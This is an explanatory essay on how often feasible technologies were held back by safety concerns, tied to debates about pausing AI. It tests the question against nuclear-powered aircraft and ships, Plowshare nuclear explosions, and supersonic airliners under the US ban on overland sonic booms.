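# How often feasible technologies were held back from deployment by safety concerns

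## What counts as a feasible technology held back by safety concerns

Some technologies work but never come into wide use. A government may refuse a permit, a company may withdraw a product for fear of lawsuits, or scientists may agree not to pursue a line of research. The usual examples are nuclear power, supersonic airliners, genetically modified crops and irradiated food, at least in some countries. People worried that each would cause accidents, illness or environmental damage, but high costs, weak demand and politics often limited their use too, so it is hard to say how often safety concerns have kept a working technology out of use. Writers on the subject give very different answers.

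### The dispute over inevitability

According to the Technological Completion Conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research and development do not effectively stop. Bostrom argued that neglect only delays a capability. If nobody funds the direct route, people may find an indirect one, or general progress may make the direct route cheap enough for a small project to finish. Bostrom noted that the conjecture could be false if a capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could develop the technology it requires but never did.

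The conjecture has no deadline, and it is only about what people will be able to do. Bostrom wrote that people might obtain a capability and never use it. If engineers knew how to build a machine but every government banned it, the conjecture could still be true.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, makes a stronger claim, about use. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use until it spreads "far and wide". Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, quotes the book's short version of this claim, "proliferation is the default". By Harrison's summary, the book also covers refusals by the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727, the Japanese shogunate, which shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China, which turned away British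 manufactures. Suleyman concludes that in all three cases "none of it worked" in the long run.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *The future of AI is already written*, writing that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely "will inevitably be created". They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley (quoted in *Water Above the Ocean*) and think that banning a technology can "only delay the inevitable". The Cosmos Institute's blog published a rebuttal arguing that people have steered technology before.

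In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace wrote that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She listed some that she guesses had substantial economic value and progressed far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. One example is vaccines against strep A. By her account, the US banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also thinks the economic incentives to develop new technologies are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illness was killing around 300,000 Americans a year.

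Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, compiled a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) and argued that it probably understates the total because it can include only documented cases. He adds that in many of the known cases, people wrongly assume the technology could never have worked because nobody built it. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts argued that regulation can stifle one industry while the rest of the economy carries on, as he believes it did with nuclear power in the United States. He conceded that most technologies are not banned and that successful bans take a concerted effort.

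These positions conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom is writing about capabilities over unlimited time, and Grace, Maas and Heninger about particular technologies over decades. Harrison makes a similar point against Suleyman: even if everything eventually spreads, that may take a year or 300 years. They still disagree about how often restraint happens, and the evidence on both sides is lopsided. Suleyman and Bhaskar illustrate their rule with pickaxes, plows, pottery, photography, phones and planes, all of which spread. Technologies that failed to spread would hardly come to mind. Grace and Maas list technologies that people stopped or slowed, but don't count those that went ahead. Harrison also objects to Suleyman's reference class, the group of past cases from which he takes a rate. Suleyman relies mostly on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and Harrison points out that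 lone tinkerers developed many of these, under pressures quite unlike those on a large company or a state.

The belief that a technology is inevitable can affect policy whether or not it is true. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses frequently described AI as unstoppable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach attributes this to a belief in inevitability, but Blumenthal himself cited a "gold rush" among developers, which is a narrower claim about competition at that moment. Whether an AI pause could hold is a separate dispute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest if losing control of the technology would do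 enough harm.

### Terms

A technology counts as feasible if it has worked in a full-scale trial or in real use, whether or not it made money. Drawings and laboratory demonstrations are not enough, because many ideas fail during scale-up.

Deployment means use at scale by customers, patients or the public. Research, testing and a developer's internal use do not count. A government can ban the sale of a product and still pay for research into it, so it matters which of the two a rule stopped. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on three case studies by Heninger, concludes that limits on deployment also held back development, in part because builders had fewer chances to learn how to cut costs.

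Restraint is any decision or pressure that keeps a technology from deployment, such as a law, a refused permit, a manufacturer's withdrawal, a professional norm or the fear of lawsuits. Maas uses the word more narrowly, for a decision to hold off indefinitely. The broader sense used here also includes temporary stops and cases that didn't result from a single decision. In a note on the same research, Maas sorts cases by whether the restraint came from one actor alone, several in coordination, or an outside party.

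A safety concern is a worry about harm to users, bystanders, the environment or later generations, including the fear of a lawsuit over such harm. Grace also counts ethical objections and even the burden of data-protection rules on survey research. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is narrower, collecting cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but passed it up over downsides that would not directly affect them. It would exclude a manufacturer that stops selling a product to avoid lawsuits, because the manufacturer is protecting itself. Leaving out such manufacturers would miss one of the most common ways that worry about harm affects businesses. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm that a product or activity causes, can drive every seller out of a market without any action by a regulator.

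A moratorium is a stop meant to be temporary. It is de facto when no law or formal decision declares it. Harrison calls Europe's halt on genetically modified organisms in the late 1990s a de facto moratorium.

Under the precautionary principle, lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protective measures. In practice, it favors restraint early, when evidence is thin. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of why that can be sensible. People in the model learn about a technology's dangers by using more of it and by letting time pass. Using more of it is risky because nobody can undo the step, while waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Holding back today keeps open the choice of stopping tomorrow if the news in the meantime is bad. The argument depends heavily on irreversibility, so it is much weaker for a product that a company can recall.

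### Four tests

A claim that safety concerns held back a technology depends on whether the technology worked, whether safety was the main reason it stayed out of use, how far the restraint reached, and how long it lasted.

The historical record usually shows whether a technology worked, because a full-scale trial either succeeded or did not. The record can mislead when restraint came early, because early restraint prevents the trial that would have shown feasibility. In Grace's example of strep A vaccines, a ban on human trials also prevents researchers from finding out whether the vaccines protect anyone. Requiring a full-scale trial therefore undercounts restraint at the research stage, but the alternative, relying on the claims of a technology's promoters, is worse.

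Safety concerns were the main reason a technology was held back if it would have come into wide use without them (the but-for test). Applying the test means judging what would have happened, and the most likely source of error is financial. Safety rules raise costs, so a project stopped by safety concerns can look like a commercial failure, while a company with a failing product may prefer to blame its regulator. AI Impacts notes that the technologies in its own cases might have stalled anyway, because their benefits to society were enormous but it was unclear which company or government could have captured them. Some long delays have nothing to do with harm. According to Maas, mechanized sawmills went unbuilt in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

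Reach covers the countries, uses and developers that the restraint affected. A national ban is easily mistaken for a worldwide one. AI Impacts observes that building nuclear plants is far more acceptable in France than in neighbouring Italy. One country's rules can still matter abroad if that country dominates the industry. Heninger argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that a cluster destroyed by regulation does not usually move to another country. He also says that copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one. Feasible technologies already exist, by definition, so restraint on them has to prevent copying, which is harder than preventing invention.

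If a restraint is still in force, its length so far is only a minimum, and someone who judges too early can mistake a pause for a permanent stop. Heninger thinks most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years, with much less evidence about pauses of 1,000 years. Grace suspects the opposite mistake is common among people who think about AI, who treat any delay that cannot last forever as worthless.

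### Four outcomes

Restraint that passes these tests can have one of four outcomes for a technology. The technology may never be deployed anywhere. Nuclear-powered aircraft may be an example, though Maas attributes their end to cost as well as risk. Some countries may use the technology while others block it, as with nuclear power, which Italy banned. It may arrive ten or more years late. Or it may be sold and later withdrawn, as chlorofluorocarbons were. Refrigerator makers used them for decades, and governments began to ban them in the late 1970s because they damage the ozone layer.

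A technology that no country has ever deployed is evidence against the claim that everything useful spreads. A block in some countries is evidence against it only for those countries, and even Barnett and his co-authors allow for delays. A block becomes a delay when a government lifts it, so a technology's classification can change.

The ten-year line is a matter of convenience. New products often take years to test and sell, so a shorter gap is hard to tell apart from ordinary slowness. Even a longer gap is weak evidence by itself that safety concerns held a technology back, since penicillin waited 11 years for a serious developer without any safety scare. The line also excludes short delays, which can do great damage. AI Impacts estimates that trials which deliberately infected volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

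### What falls outside

Weapons that states gave up for military or diplomatic reasons do not count, although both Maas and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* list weapons alongside civilian technologies. Sweden could make nuclear weapons by the late 1950s and formally abandoned its program in 1968. By Harrison's account, the government doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, thought it might drag Sweden into a war, and wanted the money for the welfare state, while public opinion turned against the bomb. Such decisions are weak evidence of what happens when a company wants to sell something that frightens people. States can also secretly continue programs they have renounced, as Heninger notes the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after signing treaties against them. Military projects do count where the worry was an accident or exposure to radiation, so nuclear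 aircraft are included.

This section also excludes technologies that lost only because a better one came along. Electric cars held as large a share of the US market as gasoline cars in the 1900s, and Maas explains their decline by the tastes of buyers, who wanted to go touring and thought the gasoline engine more masculine. That explanation does not involve safety concerns. A substitute, meaning another way to get most of the same benefit, does not rule a case out by itself. Chlorofluorocarbons had replacements, but manufacturers looked for them because of the damage to the ozone layer. Airships, which AI Impacts lists as a plausible case that it has not investigated, are harder to classify. The Hindenburg fire of 1937 frightened passengers, but airplanes were becoming the faster and cheaper way to cross an ocean at about the same time, and airships would probably have lost without the fire.

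## Checking that the technology worked: nuclear aircraft, nuclear ships and nuclear excavation

Between 1946 and the mid-1970s, governments tried to use nuclear energy to fly bombers, power cargo ships, dig harbors and free natural gas from rock. All four uses frightened people and none became common, but some of them never worked well enough to count as feasible technologies held back by safety concerns.

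Grading a technology requires stating the job it was meant to do and finding the most complete trial of that job. By a strict standard, a technology worked only if the whole machine did the job at full size. A looser standard, which allows for projects that ended before a full trial, requires only that engineers made the hardest part work and found no fundamental obstacle to the rest.

### Nuclear aircraft

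The US Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber that could reach any target in the world without refueling. It paid for a first study in May 1946, and the program ran until March 1961. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reviewed the program and put its cost at $1.04 billion. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran US nuclear research, split nearly all of it about equally.

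An ordinary jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and drives it out through a turbine and a nozzle. In a nuclear jet, a reactor supplies the heat. General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which the compressor forces air through the reactor and the fuel elements heat it. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to a heat exchanger, and a second loop of liquid metal takes it to radiators inside the engine.

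The direct cycle was simpler and further along, but it needed a large surface to heat the air, which meant a large reactor and a heavy shield. The indirect cycle allowed a smaller reactor and a lighter shield, but when the AEC compared the two in November 1959, nobody had yet used its chosen coolant in a reactor, and Pratt & Whitney had never built or run one.

Shield weight was the central problem for nuclear aircraft, because stopping neutrons and gamma rays takes a great deal of heavy material, which the aircraft has to lift. Engineers divided the shield, putting some of the material around the reactor and the rest around the crew's cabin, far forward in the aircraft. What is Nuclear's *The Story of the Atomic Airplane* describes years of shielding tests at Oak Ridge, the AEC's laboratory in Tennessee, that validated the idea. A divided shield saves weight but exposes the rest of the aircraft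 to radiation, so contractors also had to find out how well tires, oils, insulation and electronics withstood it.

The best evidence that the engines worked comes from the AEC's testing station in Idaho. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024) describes how General Electric mounted a reactor and a modified jet engine on a railway dolly, started the engine on chemical fuel, and then switched it to reactor power. The laboratory dates this first run to December 30, 1955, while GAO dates it to January 1956. The assembly weighed eighty tons, and the engineers had not tried to limit its size or weight. It also gave off more gamma radiation than they expected, which suggested that the shield would have to be even heavier.

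A later version, which General Electric ran from 1959, came closer to a real aircraft engine. It lay horizontally, had a flight-type shield and drove two turbojets. Around the end of 1960 it started both engines on nuclear heat alone. General Electric had shown that a reactor could run a jet engine, but not that the reactor could be light enough for a useful aircraft.

The contractor Convair put a small reactor aboard a converted B-36 bomber, the NB-36H, and made 47 flights by March 1957. The reactor ran during many of them, but Atomic Tourism's *Atomic Snapshots* (2021) notes that it was a radiation source for testing shields. Conventional engines powered the plane. GAO found that when the program ended, no airplane had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype of one that could. A history from Air Force Materiel Command nonetheless credits the early work at Oak Ridge with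 proving that a nuclear aircraft was feasible. That work came before General Electric's first contract in 1951, so "feasible" there can only mean that the idea looked sound in theory.

Safety was not among the stated reasons for cancelling the nuclear aircraft. Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) called the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future "still very remote" and said a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Supporters of the program claimed they could fly by 1963 for less than a fifth of that. According to Idaho National Laboratory, even they promised only a slow aircraft, whose appeal was that it would fly before a Soviet one did.

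Safety concerns had hindered the nuclear aircraft before then. In 1948 the Lexington Project, a group of experts who met at MIT, warned that the site of a crash would be uninhabitable. In 1957 safety staff in Idaho held a fuel element over burning jet fuel for two hours and found it nearly intact, but an element they heated in a furnace melted within ninety seconds and released radioactivity. That December a committee on hazards advised against flying over the continental United States in peacetime with a reactor that could release much radioactivity in a crash. A year later the AEC refused to let the Air Force use any AEC site for test flights. By then the Air Force had spent about $780,000 on plans for a base in Idaho, where the planned four-mile runway was never built.

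These decisions moved the planned flights to the coast but did not end them. In 1960 the Air Force still expected to test a prototype on the ground in Idaho and then haul it to the sea. The flight program repeatedly failed for other reasons. Officials canceled the bomber design in December 1956 because available materials would have made it too heavy and its supersonic range too short. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said nuclear aircraft had considerable potential but they could not establish a military requirement for one. A month later Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, judged the program to be at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly".

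Missiles hurt the case for a nuclear bomber more than any of these problems did. The Lexington group had predicted that missiles might make such a bomber obsolete within fifteen years. In the message ending the program, Kennedy also sped up production of Polaris submarines and enlarged production capacity for Minuteman missiles. He also cut the B-70, a supersonic bomber that burned ordinary fuel, back to a few prototypes because missiles looked cheaper and harder to destroy.

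Radiation to the crew is harder to classify. Protecting the crew required a heavy shield, which hurt the aircraft's performance, so in a sense a safety concern affected the whole design. But a bomber also needed some shielding to keep its crew fit enough to finish the mission. Accepting higher doses would have made the aircraft lighter, but it still would have had no job that missiles could not do.

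### Merchant ships

A ship can carry a heavy radiation shield, and navies had run reactors at sea since the submarine *Nautilus* in 1955. The question for merchant ships was whether a civilian crew could use a reactor to carry cargo between ordinary ports.

Two ships showed that nuclear power could propel merchant ships. The United States built the *Savannah*, a combined passenger and cargo ship, to showcase the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and it sailed from 1962 to 1970. West Germany's *Otto Hahn*, an ore carrier and research ship, ran on nuclear power from 1968 to 1979 and covered about 650,000 nautical miles.

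High operating costs did the most to end both ships' nuclear service. The *Savannah* needed roughly $2 million a year more in subsidy than a comparable oil-fired ship. Its sleek hull held too little cargo, it needed a larger and specially trained crew, and a pay dispute among its officers laid it up for part of the 1960s. Of these problems, only the extra training came partly from fear of the reactor. Cheap oil made nuclear ships less competitive, but the *Otto Hahn*'s operators replaced its reactor with diesel engines even after the 1973 oil shock. That is decent evidence that the cost problem went beyond the price of fuel in the 1960s. It is weaker evidence about large, fast container ships, which would have spread the cost of a reactor and its crew over far more cargo.

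Port access was a real but smaller obstacle for these two ships. Governments wanted to settle who would pay for an accident before they let a reactor into a harbor, and Congress had to promise up to $500 million in compensation to cover the *Savannah*. Some ports stayed closed, but the *Otto Hahn* still called at more than thirty ports in over twenty countries. Refusals would have hurt a commercial fleet more than a demonstration ship, since freighters make money by going wherever there is cargo, often at short notice.

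In Japan protest mattered much more. In 1974 local fishermen, who feared for their catch and scallop beds, tried to stop the *Mutsu* from leaving port for its first reactor tests. It sailed anyway, and at less than 2 percent of full power radiation leaked through a badly designed shield. The leak was small, but fishermen kept the ship from returning for about fifty days, and the government promised to find it a new home port. Repairs and the search for a harbor delayed the end of its trials until 1991. It performed well, and Japan retired it the next year without it ever carrying commercial cargo. Protest and port refusals explain most of the delay, but the protesters had been right about the ship's safety, and by 1991 no shipping line was waiting to order another.

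The Soviet nuclear freighter *Sevmorput* entered service in 1988. Soviet ports on the Pacific soon refused to admit it, but it worked on and off in the Arctic into the 2020s, alongside a fleet of nuclear icebreakers. Fuel is scarce on Arctic routes, so a ship that rarely refuels is worth paying extra for, and one state controls the ships and most of the ports.

### Nuclear explosions for digging and for gas

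The AEC announced Project Plowshare in June 1958 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's summary *Plowshare Program*, the United States carried out 27 Plowshare tests between December 1961 and May 1973, with 35 separate detonations. Its list of tests shows that the program was far from regular use, since 15 were for developing the explosives themselves, six tried out excavation, and only three tried to produce gas.

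The excavation tests moved large amounts of earth, but the program never made a harbor or a canal, which was its purpose. The largest test, a 104-kiloton explosion called Sedan in July 1962, left a crater about 1,280 feet wide in the Nevada desert. In 1968 the AEC fired a row of five small charges to test whether they would cut a ditch. It also studied a harbor at Cape Thompson in Alaska for years, and at one point planned to blast it out with one 200-kiloton and four 20-kiloton explosions. It dropped the idea because of environmental concerns and technical problems. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience*, a technical review of the program, concluded that neither the technical nor the economic feasibility of large-scale nuclear excavation had been shown.

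Safety concerns helped prevent a full-scale trial of nuclear excavation. An explosion that digs a crater breaks the surface and releases radioactive material, and the U.S. Department of Energy concedes that some of the projects the AEC never carried out could have caused unacceptable fallout. But planners were more confident that nuclear digging would be safe than that it would be cheaper than ordinary digging.

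Using nuclear explosions to produce gas came closer to working. Some natural gas sits in rock so dense that it barely flows to a well. An explosion deep underground opens a cavity whose roof falls in, leaving a tall chimney of rubble with cracks running into the surrounding rock. Gas collects there and a new well draws it off. The first such test, Gasbuggy, took place in New Mexico in December 1967 with a 29-kiloton device and the El Paso Natural Gas Company as a partner. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* gives the chimney's height as 335 feet and reports gas output six to eight times higher than before. Colorado had two later tests, Rulison in 1969 and Rio Blanco in 1973. Senator Gale McGee asked GAO to examine the work, and its auditors found that all three tests had raised production, according to the trade press article *Gas stimulation still has way to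 go*.

The gas was radioactive, though, mainly because of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the explosion creates. Some of the tritium replaces ordinary hydrogen in the methane, and the resulting molecules are so chemically similar to normal methane that a gas company can't simply filter them out. When a customer burns the gas, the tritium ends up in water vapor in the air. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designed the Gasbuggy device to leave little radiation behind, but the laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program* reports an undesirably high concentration of tritium. The gas from Rio Blanco was too radioactive to sell, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Rio Blanco Nuclear Test Site, Colorado*.

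Researchers expected small doses from a mature industry. In *Radiological Considerations in the Use of Natural Gas from Nuclearly Stimulated Wells*, Barton, Jacobs and colleagues (1971) calculated that people in two large metropolitan areas might receive at most 2.2 to 2.5 millirem a year, no more than a few percent of what Americans get from natural sources. Their figure assumed a tritium level that they thought large-scale production could reach, not the level in the early wells. If they were right, a gas company could have delivered gas that added very little risk, and the obstacle would have been getting regulators and customers to accept it. Colorado officials worried about contamination, and in 1974 the state's voters amended its constitution to require a statewide vote before any further nuclear detonation.

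Cost was another reason for doubt. By 1974 the gas work had cost about $82 million, and the U.S. Department of Energy reports an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 percent of that. Three first-of-a-kind experiments are a poor guide to the cost of a mature industry, so this estimate can't show that nuclear gas would always have lost money. A better reason for doubt is that hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with pressurized fluid, was becoming available and left no tritium. Scale was also a problem, because full development of the Rocky Mountain gas would have taken 400 to 1,400 detonations, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Rio Blanco Goes Ahead Despite Environmental Challenges*.

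The department's summary gives most weight to the lack of support from Congress and the public. This explanation should be treated with some caution, because the department inherited the AEC's programs and had reason to prefer it to a technical or commercial failure. The Soviet Union, which did not need voters' support, set off more than 120 explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988. Some of them sealed burning gas wells that nothing else had put out, so the technology worked at full scale for that narrow purpose, but the Soviet Union never built a nuclear excavation industry either.

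### Verdicts

| Case | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft | Did not work: none flew on nuclear power | Worked: reactors ran jet engines on the ground |
| *Savannah* and *Otto Hahn* | Worked | Worked |
| *Mutsu* | Worked, but only in trials that ended in 1991 | Worked |
| Nuclear excavation | Did not work: no harbor or canal | Partly worked: explosions dug craters and a trial ditch |
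| Nuclear gas production | Did not work: no gas reached customers | Worked: output rose in all three tests |

For aircraft, it hardly matters whether the ground tests count as proof that the technology worked, because the record suggests that missiles, weight and the lack of a mission kept the bomber out of service, rather than safety concerns. Merchant ships pass the strict test, but safety concerns were only a secondary problem for the *Savannah* and the *Otto Hahn*. The *Mutsu* is a better example of restraint because protests delayed it, although it had no commercial future in Japan.

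Gas production is the most borderline case because the verdict depends on the goal. If the goal was to get more gas out of the ground, the tests succeeded and fear of tritium stopped a feasible technology, though cost is a strong rival explanation. But the companies wanted gas they could sell, and by that standard the trial was incomplete. That stricter verdict should stand, with a note that concern about radiation was one reason nobody finished the trial. The same note applies to nuclear excavation, which never got as far.

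## Checking that safety was the reason: supersonic airliners

Supersonic airliners worked, and the British-French Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and since 1973 the United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory because of the noise. Some people think the ban is why travelers still cross the continent no faster than they did in the 1960s. Others think supersonic airliners cost too much to run.

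### Evidence for the but-for test

Nobody can observe how supersonic airliners would have fared in the 1970s without sonic booms, so the but-for test can only give an estimate. Three kinds of evidence improve that estimate.

The order of events can rule out some explanations. A regulation can't have caused a cancellation that came before anyone expected the regulation. But companies plan years ahead, so a proposed rule can deter buyers long before it takes effect.

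The reasons people gave at the time are usually more reliable than the ones they gave later, when they had a reputation to defend or a new project to promote. It also matters who was speaking, because a customer who cancels an order usually has less to hide than the manufacturer of a failed product.

The most useful evidence comes from places where the restriction did not apply. If a product also failed where it was legal, the restriction is unlikely to be the main cause. This comparison can mislead if the legal market was too small to support the industry. A ban that closes half the market can also ruin a product in the other half, because the maker has fewer sales to spread its costs over.

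### The sonic boom and the Oklahoma City trials

A plane that flies faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes, which pile up into shock waves at the nose, wings, engines and tail. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, describes how these shocks merge on the way down into two, one at the nose and one at the tail. People on the ground hear a crack like thunder, or two in quick succession. The plane drags the shock waves along for as long as it stays supersonic, not just as it passes the speed of sound, so everyone beneath its path hears a boom, across a strip that can be fifty miles wide.

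Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is about 2,116 psf. Concorde's boom at cruising speed was about 2 psf, roughly the pressure change from riding an elevator down two or three floors. The boom startles people because the change takes only a few thousandths of a second.

In 1964 the FAA tested whether a city would put up with regular sonic booms. From February 3 to July 30, Air Force jets flew supersonic over Oklahoma City, usually eight times a day starting at seven in the morning, and made 1,253 booms. The plan called for booms of about 1.5 psf at first and 2 psf later. Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago questioned nearly 3,000 residents three times during the test, asking among other things whether they could learn to live with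 eight booms a day.

Early in the 1964 sonic boom trial in Oklahoma City, more than 90 percent of residents surveyed said they could live with the booms. By the last round of the survey, 73 percent said they could, and about a quarter said they could not. Residents made about 15,000 complaints and filed nearly 4,900 damage claims, and the government paid fewer than 300 of those claims. In the first fourteen weeks, 147 windows broke in the city's two tallest buildings.

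The FAA stressed that most people could accept the booms. Opponents replied that the quarter who could not would be many millions of people under a national network of supersonic routes. It is unclear how much of the fall in acceptance came from people losing patience, because the booms were also meant to get stronger over the same months. Acceptance was probably higher in the trial than it would have been for a permanent service, because residents knew the booms would end, there were none at night, and many people in the city worked at an FAA center or an Air Force base.

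The FAA now says that public backlash against its sonic boom tests in the 1960s and 1970s led to the ban on supersonic flight over land. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) also traces the ban to opinion surveys about noise. Noise is a mild harm compared with a reactor accident, but it harms bystanders, so the ban counts as restraint over a safety concern. This does not establish that the ban caused the shortage of supersonic airliners.

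### The American airliner

President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner in June 1963, just after Pan Am took options on Concorde. The government agreed to pay most of the development cost. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design that would carry more than 250 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound. Its movable wing turned out to be too heavy, and in 1968 Boeing replaced it with a fixed one.

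On March 18, 1971, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to stop paying for the program. The Senate followed on March 24, by 51 to 46. An attempt to revive the program failed in the Senate that May. The government had spent about $1 billion, and Boeing never finished a prototype.

The ban on supersonic flight over land came two years after this vote, but it still influenced the program, because in 1968 Congress had given the FAA power to regulate sonic booms, and in 1970 the FAA had proposed the ban. Officials had already accepted that the plane would fly supersonic only over water. Their forecast of about 500 sales by 1990 took that limit into account, and they expected the government to recover its money after about 300. So the program's defenders in 1971 did not think losing overland routes would make it fail.

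Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition in Congress, attacked the program as a subsidy for well-off travelers. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson also opposed it. Environmental groups objected to sonic booms, engine noise at airports and the effect of the exhaust on the upper atmosphere.

Ozone had less to do with the vote than people often suppose. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Early in March 1971 the physicist James McDonald told a House subcommittee that water vapor from a fleet of supersonic airliners would thin the ozone and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Supporters of the plane ridiculed him for his interest in UFOs. The better-known warning came from the chemist Harold Johnston, who calculated that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust could destroy a large share of the ozone. *Science* published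 his paper in August 1971, five months after the vote.

A federal research program then studied the question for three years. It found that a few dozen Concordes would have a negligible effect but that a large fleet would need much cleaner engines. Later estimates of the effect rose and fell as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. Ozone might have become a serious obstacle to the American plane in the mid-1970s, but the plane had already been cancelled.

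The Senate vote would have gone the other way if three senators had changed sides, so worry about noise and the atmosphere may well have decided it. That doesn't show the plane would otherwise have come into wide use. Congress had not banned it, and Boeing could have continued with private money but chose not to. Within three years, the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Even if the program had survived, an expensive airliner that burned a lot of fuel would probably have failed in the market a few years later.

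### Concorde

By the late 1960s sixteen airlines had taken 74 options to buy Concorde. An airline could drop its options at little cost. Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs on January 31, 1973, and most of the others followed. The FAA issued its final rule banning supersonic flight over land about two months after Pan Am and TWA withdrew.

That order of events is weak evidence by itself, since airlines had known about the proposed ban for almost three years. Pan Am's explanation, which did not mention the sonic boom, is better evidence. Pan Am said that Concorde had less range, carried less and cost more to run than the new wide-body jets, so fares would have to be much higher. The airline flew almost entirely between the United States and other countries, so a ban on supersonic flight over American land affected it very little.

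Concorde's capacity, fuel use and range support Pan Am's complaint. The plane had about 100 seats and burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It could reach New York from London or Paris, but it could not cross the Pacific without refueling. Only British Airways and Air France bought it. The British and French governments owned these airlines, had paid to develop the plane, and sold the last few aircraft for a token price.

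Concorde's scheduled flights began in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro via Dakar. Flights to Washington followed in May. New York's airport authority kept the plane out until late 1977 because of its noise on takeoff and landing, a separate problem from the sonic boom. The authority gave way only after losing in court. Over the next few years Air France dropped Rio, Caracas and Washington, leaving New York as its only regular Concorde destination. British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde from the mid-1980s, mostly between London and New York, but it never had to repay the plane's development costs.

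A Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people and grounding the fleet for more than a year. Demand also weakened, and both airlines stopped flying Concorde in 2003. The crash can't explain the plane's poor sales, because the last Concorde was built two decades earlier.

### Did the ban or the economics keep supersonic airliners rare?

Some politicians blame regulation. *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight* (2026), from the office of Texas Republican congressman Troy Nehls, quotes him as saying that FAA rules have held back American innovation "for decades". The FAA now calls the ban an unnecessary restraint on the growth of US aviation. Both were promoting a policy, but there is a reasonable argument behind their statements.

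The ban kept supersonic service off the New York to Los Angeles route, one of the busiest in the world for passengers who pay high fares. Other countries also restricted sonic booms. British Airways and Singapore Airlines opened a Concorde route to Singapore in December 1977 and suspended it after three return flights because Malaysia objected to the noise. In 1979 and 1980 the American airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas with many empty seats. The ban kept these flights just below the speed of sound, and without it Braniff would have had a much faster service to sell.

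The ban may also have stopped the plane from getting better. Manufacturers usually improve an airliner after the first version sells, and Britain and France had studied a Concorde with longer range and quieter engines. With fourteen planes in service, there was no money to develop it. AI Impacts found the same effect in the cases it studied.

There is more evidence that costs were to blame. The North Atlantic, perhaps the world's best market for a fast and expensive plane, stayed open to supersonic flight, as did the other oceans, yet no privately owned airline bought a Concorde to fly there. Several of the Concorde routes that closed ran mainly over water. Even if access to land routes had tripled the number of Concordes in service, airlines would have had only 42, while Boeing sold more than 1,500 747s.

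The closest thing to a test over land came from the Soviet Union, which let its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, fly at full speed between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan. Aeroflot, the state airline, made only 55 passenger flights with it, between November 1977 and June 1978, and then withdrew it from passenger service. This is weak evidence about what a good plane could have done, because the Tu-144 was unreliable and used even more fuel than Concorde.

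Later projects are harder to judge. The American company Aerion, which was designing a supersonic business jet, closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money, although its customers could legally have flown at full speed over the sea. But its designers had to consider other rules besides the ban on supersonic flight over land. In 1978 the FAA also barred planes from causing sonic booms on the American coast as they approached or left, after finding that Concorde's booms could reach land from far offshore. In 1990 it proposed noise limits for supersonic planes at airports, but in 1994 it withdrew the proposal and said that future supersonic planes could be no louder than ordinary jets. An investor in the 1990s or 2000s therefore faced a closed domestic market and no settled rules for other routes.

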